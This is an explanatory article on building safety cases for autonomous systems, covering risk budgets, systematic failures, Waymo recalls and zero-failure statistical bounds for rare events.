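# Assuring rare events and non-deterministic behaviour in the safety case of an autonomous system

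## Safety cases and behaviour that tests cannot easily repeat

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, medical devices and, more recently, driverless vehicles, usually because a regulator or customer wants reasons to trust the system before letting it run. The rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted on 24 June 2026 follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

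Much of the evidence in an ordinary safety case comes from tests that anyone can repeat. An inspector who doubts that a crane hook can hold twice its rated load, for example, can run the load test again the next morning. Some properties of autonomous systems cannot be tested this way. A failure may be so rare that no feasible amount of testing would be likely to reveal it. The system may pass a test and then fail the same test an hour later. It will also meet some situations that nobody anticipated.

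### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, sets out the parts of such a case. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is the material that bears on the claim, such as test records, analyses and data from use. The argument is the reasoning that links the two. It usually also rests on assumptions, which the writers of the case should state openly.

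The safety case for a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse might have the top claim that the robot will not run into a worker. Two smaller claims support it: the robot's infrared camera detects any worker within ten metres, and the robot can stop in less than ten metres. Detection trials support the first, and brake tests on the warehouse floor support the second. If both are true, the robot stops before it reaches the worker. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) uses infrared detection to show how much can depend on an assumption. The camera works only if a worker's body heat gets through their clothing. If the warehouse opens a cold store and hands out insulated jackets, the trial records are still accurate, but they no longer support the detection claim.

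This is why the working group wants evidence to be relevant as well as trustworthy. Trustworthy evidence comes from competent people, and others can check it. Relevance is harder to maintain, because someone has to justify every difference between the conditions in which the evidence was gathered and those the claim covers. These conditions also change over time, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the safety case as something developers maintain for as long as the system is in use, with evidence that the system will keep operating safely as its surroundings change.

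### Autonomous systems and their operating conditions

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. Examples include robotaxis, delivery robots, medical robots, drones and unmanned boats. Their designers seldom control the places where they work. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that the environment may be underspecified or even unknown at design time. This makes unsafe situations that nobody anticipated more likely.

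Developers address this partly by limiting the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, known as its operational design domain (ODD). For a car, these include places, weather, times of day and types of road (British Standards Institution, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). The University of York advises developers to show that the vehicle is safe within its ODD, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Hawkins and colleagues accordingly split the top claim of a safety case into the claims that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and that it remains so when it leaves that context.

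On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to stop them driving at times and in places with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. This interim remedy made the cars less likely to encounter such floods. Waymo described the episode in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A final remedy was still in development at the time of filing.

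### Three reasons a property is hard to reproduce

Engineers can describe exactly the rare trigger they want to test, such as a flooded fast road, but they will almost never encounter it in ordinary driving. They can flood a test track or simulate the water instead. These tests show how the car behaves in a flood, but not how often cars will meet one. A claim about harm per mile also needs that frequency, which engineers can estimate from weather records, maps and fleet logs.

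Sometimes a situation is common and cheap to stage, but its outcome varies between trials. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three cars with driver assistance, none of them driverless, towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark, and varied its clothes and the street lighting. The Subaru stopped fully in 52 of 53 trials. It hit the mannequin once, when the figure wore reflective strips under dim lighting, though it stopped in the other trials with the same strips and lighting. The results do not show whether the software varied or whether some small unmeasured difference, perhaps the angle of a strip, changed the outcome. The consequence for the safety case is much the same. A single pass or collision would have been weak evidence here, so the engineers need many repeats of the same test and a failure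 rate with its margin of uncertainty.

Engineers cannot repeat a test for a situation that nobody has thought of, or count how often it occurs. Adler and Klaes imagine mobile robots in an open work yard, among cyclists and other moving things. If the engineers have overlooked some type of moving object, a robot can swerve as its specification requires and still swerve wrongly for that object. The relevant evidence is how thoroughly people searched for missing situations, how often new ones still turn up, and what the system does when it meets something unfamiliar.

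A real incident can be both rare and hard to repeat. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a collision in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup that sat at an angle across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. Few test plans are likely to have included this rare situation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a more recent collision, in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's hand signals at an intersection until something briefly blocked the officer from view. That situation is also uncommon, and a rerun might well end differently if the officer disappeared from view half a second later.

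The Phoenix case had no such variability. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

### Why a trained model's failures recur

Safety engineers divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time because of physical degradation, such as a cracked solder joint. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* takes this definition from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in design, software or training, and it recurs when its triggering conditions recur. The formal definition, which the International Electrotechnical Commission repeats in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), adds that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like can eliminate it, so replacing a part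 with an identical one will not.

According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted on a safety mailing list under the heading *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, but not rates of systematic failure, because the events that lead to it cannot easily be predicted. Adler and Klaes explain that the standards treat every software fault as systematic and so apply their probability targets only to random hardware faults. For the most demanding class of safety function, the target is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that models for common classification tasks get between one case in ten and one in a thousand wrong, even after developers have taken the usual precautions. The lowest of these error rates is still ten times the highest failure rate the target allows.

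A trained model does not wear out. Its developers fix its parameters at release and copy them to every vehicle, so every copy shares any weakness that training left on some kind of input. Some systems add randomness when they run, so a failure may appear in only some of the runs, but its cause is still in the design. The other two cars in Kidd and Spivey's experiment show how narrow such a weakness can be. The Honda did not slow down in any trial in which the mannequin wore a reflective jacket or reflective strips, although under street lighting it slowed for plain black and plain white clothes. The Mazda cut its speed by an average of 84% for black clothes under the brightest lighting, but it did not slow for black clothes with reflective strips under any lighting. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke the human outline into separate pieces.

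An average hides this kind of failure. Suppose a car meets someone in reflective strips on one drive in 10,000 and never brakes for them. Its overall record looks the same as that of a car whose sensor blanks out at random once in 10,000 drives, but the first car is far more dangerous to a road crew wearing reflective strips at night, because it will never brake for them. Later tests by AAA, the American motoring association, found a similar pattern. Braking systems avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019, but the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews had effects that ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection (AASHTO Journal, in *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*).

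Systematic failures can also affect several vehicles in a fleet at about the same time. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo put the number of affected vehicles at 3,871 and said all of them had the defect. If faults were random, independent and rare enough to be tolerable, seven cars in one region would almost never fail on the same day.

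The same property also means that one software update can repair every car, provided it fixes the cause. Waymo finished updating the affected vehicles on 29 June, and the changes included better recognition of construction zones. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), partly because they could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. The June update may have missed part of the cause, or the later events may have had a different cause. In either case, repairing the software and then passing a test was not enough to support the claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes.

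### Koopman and Wagner's statement of the problem

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of Edge Case Research warned that developers could not reach safe deployment at scale by repeatedly testing a vehicle and patching whatever failed. Koopman has since made a similar complaint about Waymo in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He counts the construction-zone trouble as the third case, after flooded roads and stopped school buses, in which a quick fix was followed by further incidents and a recall.

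The 2016 paper gives the example of a fleet of one million vehicles, each driven for an hour a day, with a target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The fleet drives a million hours a day, so if it just met the target, it would have one such failure about every thousand days. No test programme before release comes near a billion hours.

Koopman and Wagner started from the V model, the development process behind ISO 26262, which is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers work down one side of the V from requirements to design to code, then up the other side with tests, tying each type of test to a requirement or design document at the same level. Koopman and Wagner identified five areas where autonomy makes this process harder to apply.

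- The driver is out of the loop. Conventional analysis gives a car credit for a human who can control it when something fails, and a driverless car has earned none of that credit.
- The requirements are complex. Nobody can easily write down everything a car should do in traffic.
- Some algorithms are non-deterministic, so a test may not give the same result twice.
- Other algorithms are inductive: they learn a rule from examples, and no engineer writes the rule.
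- The system must be fail-operational. A cruise control can switch itself off and leave the rest to the driver, but a driverless car at speed has to keep working until it has reached a safe state.

Inductive learning undermines the V model most. In a conventional project, someone writes a requirement that the car shall stop for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a reviewer can trace it to the design, code and test. A gap shows up as a requirement without a test or code without a requirement. With a trained model, the requirement is implicit in the training data, according to Koopman and Wagner's slides for the paper. The model learns what counts as a pedestrian from thousands of labelled pictures. If none of them showed a person in reflective strips, the omission appears in no document, and a reviewer who checks every link between requirements and tests will find them all in place.

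Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The car may have stopped for the mannequin because of its outline, or because of some feature that test mannequins have and people in the street do not. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018), Koopman and Wagner proposed observability points, which are places in the system's architecture where engineers can inspect intermediate results to check that the vehicle passed for the right reason.

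"Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation" (2016) describes certifying the learning algorithms in driverless cars as hard. It suggests that designing the whole system so that engineers can rely more on established assurance methods may be more practical. For example, they could pair a complex driving function with a simpler safety function, release vehicles into easy conditions first, and inject faults deliberately to reach unusual cases sooner.

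A team that takes this advice can work in a fairly natural order, starting by wording the claim so precisely that evidence could count for or against it. The team then works out how much of the claim a failure-free operating record can support, repeats the tests whose outcome varies, and simulates failures too rare to wait for. It uses monitors and fallbacks to limit the harm from the failures that remain, and it searches for unforeseen situations both before release and in service. The team can put the argument together and judge whether it holds only after these steps. Developers of language models and AI agents now face the same tasks, though their rare events are outputs rather than traffic situations.

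## Stating a claim that evidence can support

"The system is safe in rare situations" is too vague to test because it does not specify which situations, what counts as harm or how many miles. Almost any record would be compatible with it. Engineers have to replace it with narrower claims that a measurement could contradict.

The safety team of a hypothetical driverless taxi service claims at most one fatal collision per 100 million miles. The claim gives a number, but two honest analysts could still disagree about whether the same fleet records support it. The team has to settle six points before it collects its evidence.

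| Part of the claim | The taxi service's choice (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | A collision involving a taxi in which someone dies within 30 days, whoever caused it |
| Unit | Miles driven without a human driver |
| Limit | 1 per 100 million miles |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| ODD | Streets in one city with speed limits up to 45 mph, day and night, without snow |
| Software version | Release 7, on one vehicle model |

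The definition of failure can change the result even when the driving is identical. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The taxi team counts them, so its record will look worse, and any human record it is compared with has to count them too.

The unit for a failure rate depends on the kind of hazard. When another car cuts in abruptly, the danger is over in seconds, so Werling and colleagues count these events and estimate how often the system fails per event. Following a truck can last an hour, so they use the share of driving time spent behind trucks and the number of failures per hour of truck-following.

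The confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be. At 95%, the team uses a method whose upper bound falls below the true rate in at most one case in twenty. The software version matters because an update can remove one failure and introduce another, so miles driven on release 6 support a claim about release 7 only if the team justifies applying them to the new release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes approving a specific configuration of the company's driving system for a specific ODD, use case and vehicle platform.

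### Choosing the limit

The taxi team could take its limit from the record of human drivers, adopt a fixed number, or start from the legal idea of unreasonable risk.

Human drivers are the most familiar benchmark. People already live with the risk they pose, accident statistics exist, and politicians and passengers can understand the comparison. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The system must achieve a positive risk balance, meaning that switching it on reduces risk on average. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. The system's rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than one, must stay below that, and the same test applies separately to deaths and to injuries of any severity.

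However, a fair comparison is hard to construct. The driverless car company Cruise compared the crash rate of its first million driverless miles with that of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points to a bias that would make the human crash rate look higher than it is. Even a fair average may not show who gets hurt. If a fleet halves deaths among passengers and raises them slightly among pedestrians, the total falls, but pedestrians bear more risk for the passengers' benefit. Koopman and Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), list such risk transfer, along with negligence and equity, among the reasons why a lower total than that of human drivers is not enough. The tolerable level of risk may also differ between an autonomous system and its non-autonomous equivalent,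 as Hawkins and colleagues point out, so a direct comparison may not show whether the system is safe enough.

A fixed target avoids the comparison. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes a limit of one failure per billion operating hours from aerospace and divides it among the failure modes of a camera-based emergency braking system. A regulator can set such a number before the system exists, and it does not shift when accident records change. But a number borrowed from aircraft may have little relevance to roads. At an average speed of 30 mph, the taxi service's limit equals one fatal collision in 3.3 million hours. The aerospace limit is 300 times stricter, and it applies to failures, many of which would kill nobody. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, put the limit for matching an average German driver at one accident per 100,000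 hours. That is 10,000 times looser than the aerospace figure, and differences this large matter more than any refinement in the testing.

Standards and laws usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition can cover problems that an average accident rate misses, such as a car that repeatedly breaks a traffic rule but has not yet hit anyone. It also lets developers weigh caution against mobility, since a taxi that never leaves the depot is safe but transports no one. However, engineers cannot measure whether a system meets the definition until someone specifies where unreasonable risk begins.

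Regulators have not set a consistent standard for acceptable risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that neither the UN nor the EU rules they examined define risk. Both call it unreasonable when it exceeds the risk from a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, so the benchmark is still a human driver. One passage of the German rules allows no significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic, while another requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. A third requires the authority to revoke a permit if it cannot rule out hazards to life and limb, which, taken literally, would ban every vehicle.

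The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a provision in the draft EU rules that let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. It wanted the authorities to set them.

A safety case can combine these approaches. Including a number in the top claim makes it testable, and separate limits for particular groups and situations protect people whose higher risk would be hidden in the average. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a similar split between global criteria, which require data from real operation to evaluate, and criteria for individual scenarios.

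### Dividing the limit among situations

The taxi team cannot test "one fatal collision per 100 million miles" directly before release, but it can break the rate into parts. Suppose the team sorts everything the taxis meet into situations, numbered *i*. For each situation it needs three quantities:

- *eᵢ*, the exposure: encounters per mile;
- *fᵢ*, the conditional failure probability: the share of encounters in which the system fails;
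- *hᵢ*, the probability of harm given failure: the share of those failures in which someone dies.

Over *M* miles, the fleet can expect *eᵢM* encounters with situation *i*. It fails in *eᵢfᵢM* of them, and *eᵢfᵢhᵢM* end in a death. Adding up all situations and dividing by *M* gives the harm rate:

**Harm rate = Σ eᵢ × fᵢ × hᵢ**

Expected numbers can be added even if encounters influence one another, so this step does not assume independence. It does assume that each fatal collision belongs to exactly one situation and follows from something the team has defined as a failure. Popov and colleagues model cases that complicate the second assumption. Some hazards resolve themselves even though the car missed them, for instance when the car ahead speeds up again, and the factor *hᵢ* accounts for these. Others end in an accident even though the car detected them, for instance when another vehicle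 cuts in too close. The team has to define failure broadly enough to include these accidents or add a separate term for them.

For people lying in the lane at night, the team allows one fatal collision per billion miles, which is a tenth of its budget, and leaves the rest for all other situations. It assumes that the taxis meet one such person per million miles. They would then meet 1,000 in a billion miles, so the permitted probability of a death is 1 in 1,000 per encounter. If half of all impacts were fatal, the taxis could hit one in 500 of the people they meet lying in the lane.

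*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk in the same way, by combining exposure, crash probability and consequences over all scenarios in the ODD. Werling and colleagues also separate the probability that bad behaviour leads to a collision from the probability that the collision injures someone. One of their examples is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which the system meets once every 50 hours. If the system fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. They allow this scenario one death per billion hours, a tenth of the human rate in their illustrative statistics. Dividing that allowance by 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 gives a permitted failure probability of 1 in 2 million, which is far too low to check by re-enacting the scene on a test track.

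The same arithmetic can show that a requirement is unnecessary. Trees falling between the BMW and the car ahead would endanger the BMW about six times per billion hours. Even if the system never reacted and one case in ten caused a severe injury, there would be 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours. Werling and colleagues accept that risk without mitigation. In another example, automatic lane changes would need an unrealistically low failure rate from the planned sensors, so they advise dropping the function.

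A team can also meet its budget by making the car drive more slowly. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) limit how often a car may hit a pedestrian at different impact speeds, from once in 100,000 hours below 10 km/h to once in a billion hours above 40 km/h. For impacts at 10 to 20 km/h, the limit is once in a million hours. They assume that a pedestrian appears on the road once in 10,000 hours on urban roads with a 70 km/h speed limit, so at most 1% of these encounters may end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h. In their example, simulations of an existing braking function give 5% even when the car drives at 60 km/h, so it would have to drive more slowly than that on these roads until the function improves.

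The formula is easy to misuse when conditions vary within a situation. Suppose half of the taxi service's encounters with people lying in the lane happen on slow, lit streets, where it hits 1 person in 10,000 and a tenth of the impacts are fatal. The other half happen on fast, dark roads, where it hits 3 in 1,000 and nine-tenths of the impacts are fatal. Multiplying the average failure probability by the average of the two fatality shares gives 0.78 deaths per 1,000 encounters, which is within the limit. The true figure is 1.36, because most of the failures happen on the fast, dark roads, where impacts are more likely to be fatal. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting such a scenario into sub-scenarios, using cautious estimates, or building a more detailed model.

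### From the vehicle's limit to a trained component

The permitted probability of 1 in 1,000 applies to the whole taxi. The team that trains the person detector needs its own requirement, and how strict it is depends on the rest of the system.

If a car relied on a single sensor to see the partly blocking vehicle, that sensor would have to miss it no more than once in 2 million encounters. Werling and colleagues instead use camera, radar and lidar channels, and the car brakes when at least two of the three signal it to. In a simplified example, the three channels miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, the vote fails with an estimated probability of about 1 in 90,000. By the same reasoning, three equally good channels could each miss about one blocking vehicle in 2,450 and still meet the limit of 1 in 2 million.

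This large relief depends entirely on the channels failing independently. If a shared cause, such as low sun on wet paint, made two channels fail together once in a million encounters, that cause alone would produce twice the permitted failure probability, however good the channels were individually. Werling and colleagues train the channels on separate datasets to make joint failures less likely, and they treat independence as an initial assumption to be examined in later analysis.

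Krook and colleagues add the probabilities of component failures, so they don't need to assume that the failures are independent. They specify how the sensing, planning and braking components must behave, and propose a formal proof that the car hits no pedestrian as long as all three meet their specifications and pedestrians behave as the model assumes. A collision then requires at least one component to violate its specification. If the probabilities of these violations add up to at most 1%, the probability of a collision is also at most 1%. Their example divides this 1% among the components arbitrarily, and they leave others to validate the assumptions about pedestrians.

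Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a neural network's performance requirement from a safety limit on the whole system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A safety analysis allows 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation. The network examines 12 images of a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6, so seven or more misses cause a failure. If misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this limit. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 10%, at which the system would miss about one sign in 20,000.

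A network that is wrong one time in ten can thus satisfy a limit of one in 5,000 if its errors on successive images are independent. But successive images of the same sign look alike, and a network that misses the first may well miss all twelve. In the extreme case, the system would fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit, while the network still met its 10% requirement. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and assumes independence only to set the requirement. Verification has to use realistic image sequences and count missed signs as well as missed images.

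Another weakness of average accuracy is that it weights each situation by its share of the test set, which may have little to do with how often the situation causes harm. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested an object detector on a public set of driving images. It found 65% of the people overall and 65% in clear daylight, but 58% at night in rain and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Deleting the fog images would leave the overall figure at 65%. Herd and colleagues therefore keep a separate estimate for each situation, with its own uncertainty, and weight it by how often the situation occurs. The fog estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 22 people, so the engineers should collect more fog data or keep the car out of fog.

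The effect would be more extreme in the taxi service. Suppose the taxis pass ten pedestrians per mile. Someone lying in the lane at night is then one pedestrian in ten million, and missing every such person would lower a detector's average accuracy by only 0.00001 percentage points. If half of the resulting impacts were fatal, the fleet would kill 500 people per billion miles in this situation alone, compared with its limit of ten for all situations together.

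An average can also hide the size of individual errors. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and language into driving actions, and measures how much sensor noise they tolerate. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe errors, so that two conditions with the same mean error can receive different ratings. It does not derive that cap from a target level of harm, so a step between the vehicle's limit and the component's is still missing.

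### How a budget goes wrong

The taxi team's limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on its assumption of one encounter per million miles. If the taxis meet someone lying in the lane every 100,000 miles, the same performance produces ten deaths per billion miles, which uses up the budget for the entire service. Counting a few encounters gives only a rough estimate of the rate, since three sightings in three million miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from about 0.2 to 2.9 encounters per million miles. The fleet's logs may also leave out the cases that matter most, because a detector that does not recognise people lying down will not record them.

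Exposure also depends on how the service operates. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues against treating exposure as independent of the driving system. Popov and colleagues, for example, use recordings of human drivers to estimate how often hazards arise. But taxis that wait outside bars at closing time will meet more people lying in the road than commuters' cars will, and a car that brakes unusually hard may create hazards behind it. The team should therefore state its exposure figure as a claim with its own evidence and margin, and keep checking it in service.

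Sorting encounters into situations is also difficult because some encounters fit more than one situation and others fit none. Someone lying in a construction zone at night could belong to the night budget or the construction budget. Two teams may each leave the case to the other, or both may claim credit for the same successful test. Someone sitting on the kerb at dusk may belong to neither budget, and some situations will be missing from the list. A written rule should assign every encounter to exactly one situation, with part of the budget held back for unlisted situations. Wrong labels can also distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog group, even small amounts visibly raised the group's estimated performance, because there were so few genuine fog results to outweigh them.

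A team can also make almost any result pass by setting the limit after seeing the result. Suppose simulation shows two deaths per 1,000 encounters with people lying in the lane. The team could double that situation's budget, or define the worst cases, people in dark clothes on wet roads, as a new situation with a generous limit. Some adjustment is legitimate, and Werling and colleagues treat early budgets as provisional, moving shares between scenarios once they know what the system can do. Before the final evaluation, though, the team should fix the total budget, the shares and the boundaries between situations in writing, then test against them with data that was not used to choose them.

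Narrowing the ODD is often the most effective way to reduce risk. It can also make a human benchmark stricter, as Werling and colleagues note, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the easier conditions that remain. The greater danger is that the ODD is narrowed on paper while the cars keep driving in the excluded conditions. Suppose the taxi service excludes unlit roads and sets its exposure there to zero, but the cars still use them when a lit road is closed or the street lamps fail. If a tenth of the encounters with people lying in the lane still happen there, and half of those are fatal, the overall probability of death is 1 in 20 per encounter, 50 times the permitted figure. Waymo's interim flood remedy did restrict the cars themselves, through weather controls and map changes. A claim that relies on a narrower ODD needs similar controls, along with records of how often the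 cars leave it.

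## What a record of operation without failures can show

Suppose the taxi service claims at most one fatal collision per 100 million miles, and it has driven 100 million miles on release 7 without a death. This record is only weak evidence for the claim. A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet with twice the permitted rate would have a 14% chance. The team can calculate how many more miles it needs.

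### The zero-failure bound

Call the true rate of fatal collisions *r* per mile and the distance driven *T*. Divide the distance into *n* short stretches of equal length. The chance of a fatal collision in any one stretch is about *rT/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *rT/n*)ⁿ, provided the stretches are independent. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches a simpler expression:

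**Probability of no failure = e^(−rT)**

For 95% confidence, a record without failures must be at most 5% likely if the true rate is at or above the limit. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *rT* must be about 3, so the required distance is about 3/*r*. For a limit of one fatal collision per 100 million miles, the team needs about 300 million miles without one. Conversely, after *T* miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/*T*.

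Confidence in this sense describes the test, which a fleet whose failure rate is above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the rate.

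The claim about people lying in the lane at night is harder to support. It allows one death per 1,000 encounters, so the team needs about 3,000 encounters without a death. At one encounter per million miles, that takes 3 billion miles. If the team assumes that half of all impacts are fatal, it can count impacts instead of deaths. The limit is then one impact per 500 encounters, and 1,500 encounters without an impact are enough. That still takes 1.5 billion miles, and the team also has to defend its assumption.

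The taxis also have to be much safer than the claim requires to be reasonably sure of passing the test. A fleet with half the permitted rate of fatal collisions has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without one, and a fleet with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about one time in four.

If there is one fatal collision along the way, the figure of 3 rises to about 4.7, so the team needs 474 million miles in total with no second fatal collision. After two, it needs 630 million with no third. The team should decide in advance what it will do after a failure. If it plans to stop at 300 million miles but continues to 474 million whenever there has been one fatal collision, a fleet exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time rather than 5%. In practice the engineers would probably change the software after a death, and Zhao and colleagues note that such a redesign could make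 the earlier data obsolete.

### Representative, independent and unchanged

The formula is valid only if the test miles are representative of future driving. Suppose all the fatal collisions happen on wet nights, which make up 5% of the taxi service's future driving but only 2% of its test miles. The 300 million test miles then carry only as much risk as 120 million miles of real service. A fleet whose fatality rate is exactly at the limit would have a 30% chance of completing them without a death.

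The calculation also treats failures as independent. Cars that share software can fail together, as when seven Waymo cars entered construction zones on one day. If fatal collisions came in groups of five, perhaps during a few storms, a fleet that averaged one collision per 100 million miles would have only one group per 500 million. It would have a 55% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal collision. The team should therefore count the storms the fleet has driven through as well as the miles.

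Finally, the formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same, although any software update can change it.

### Three classic papers on the limits of testing

Software engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before driverless cars. Demonstrating a target of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a record without failures predicts little. If an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates and then observes *T* hours without a failure, the assessor's probability density for the failure rate *r* becomes *T*e^(−rT). Averaging the chance of surviving another *T* hours over that density gives one half. By the same reasoning, 300 million miles without a death would give the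 taxi service an even chance of driving another 300 million without one.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also showed that developers cannot reduce the testing needed by running several separately written programs and multiplying their small failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low rates takes as much testing as demonstrating the reliability of the whole system. The same objection applies to the camera, radar and lidar channels of the BMW system.

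*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a fatality rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

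No developer is likely to drive that far before release. After release, the required distance has become less of an obstacle, and sooner than many people expected. Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo, then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, might need 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. By September 2026 it was giving about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

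### What Waymo's mileage has settled

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. That is almost exactly the distance given in *Driving to Safety*. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

The comparison has plenty of data on crashes that caused injuries of any severity. Waymo's cars had about 183 such crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance at Waymo's benchmark rate for them. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The same is true of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, which were also down by 82%.

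Crashes with serious injuries are much rarer, but Waymo's rate is also clearly below its human benchmark for these. The published figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, against about 58 expected. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it could not get a police report in time, so the true count may be higher, but even six crashes would put the upper bound at about a fifth of the human rate.

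The results for individual cities are less clear. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had no serious crashes, and Waymo lists each as a 100% reduction, but the zero-failure bound differs between the three cities.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected at human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
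| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Drivers with the human rate would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of a clean record in Los Angeles, but a 15% chance in Atlanta. Austin is borderline because its bound in the table is below the human rate, but a two-sided interval would put it slightly above. Waymo reports two-sided intervals, which replace the 3 in the formula with 3.7.

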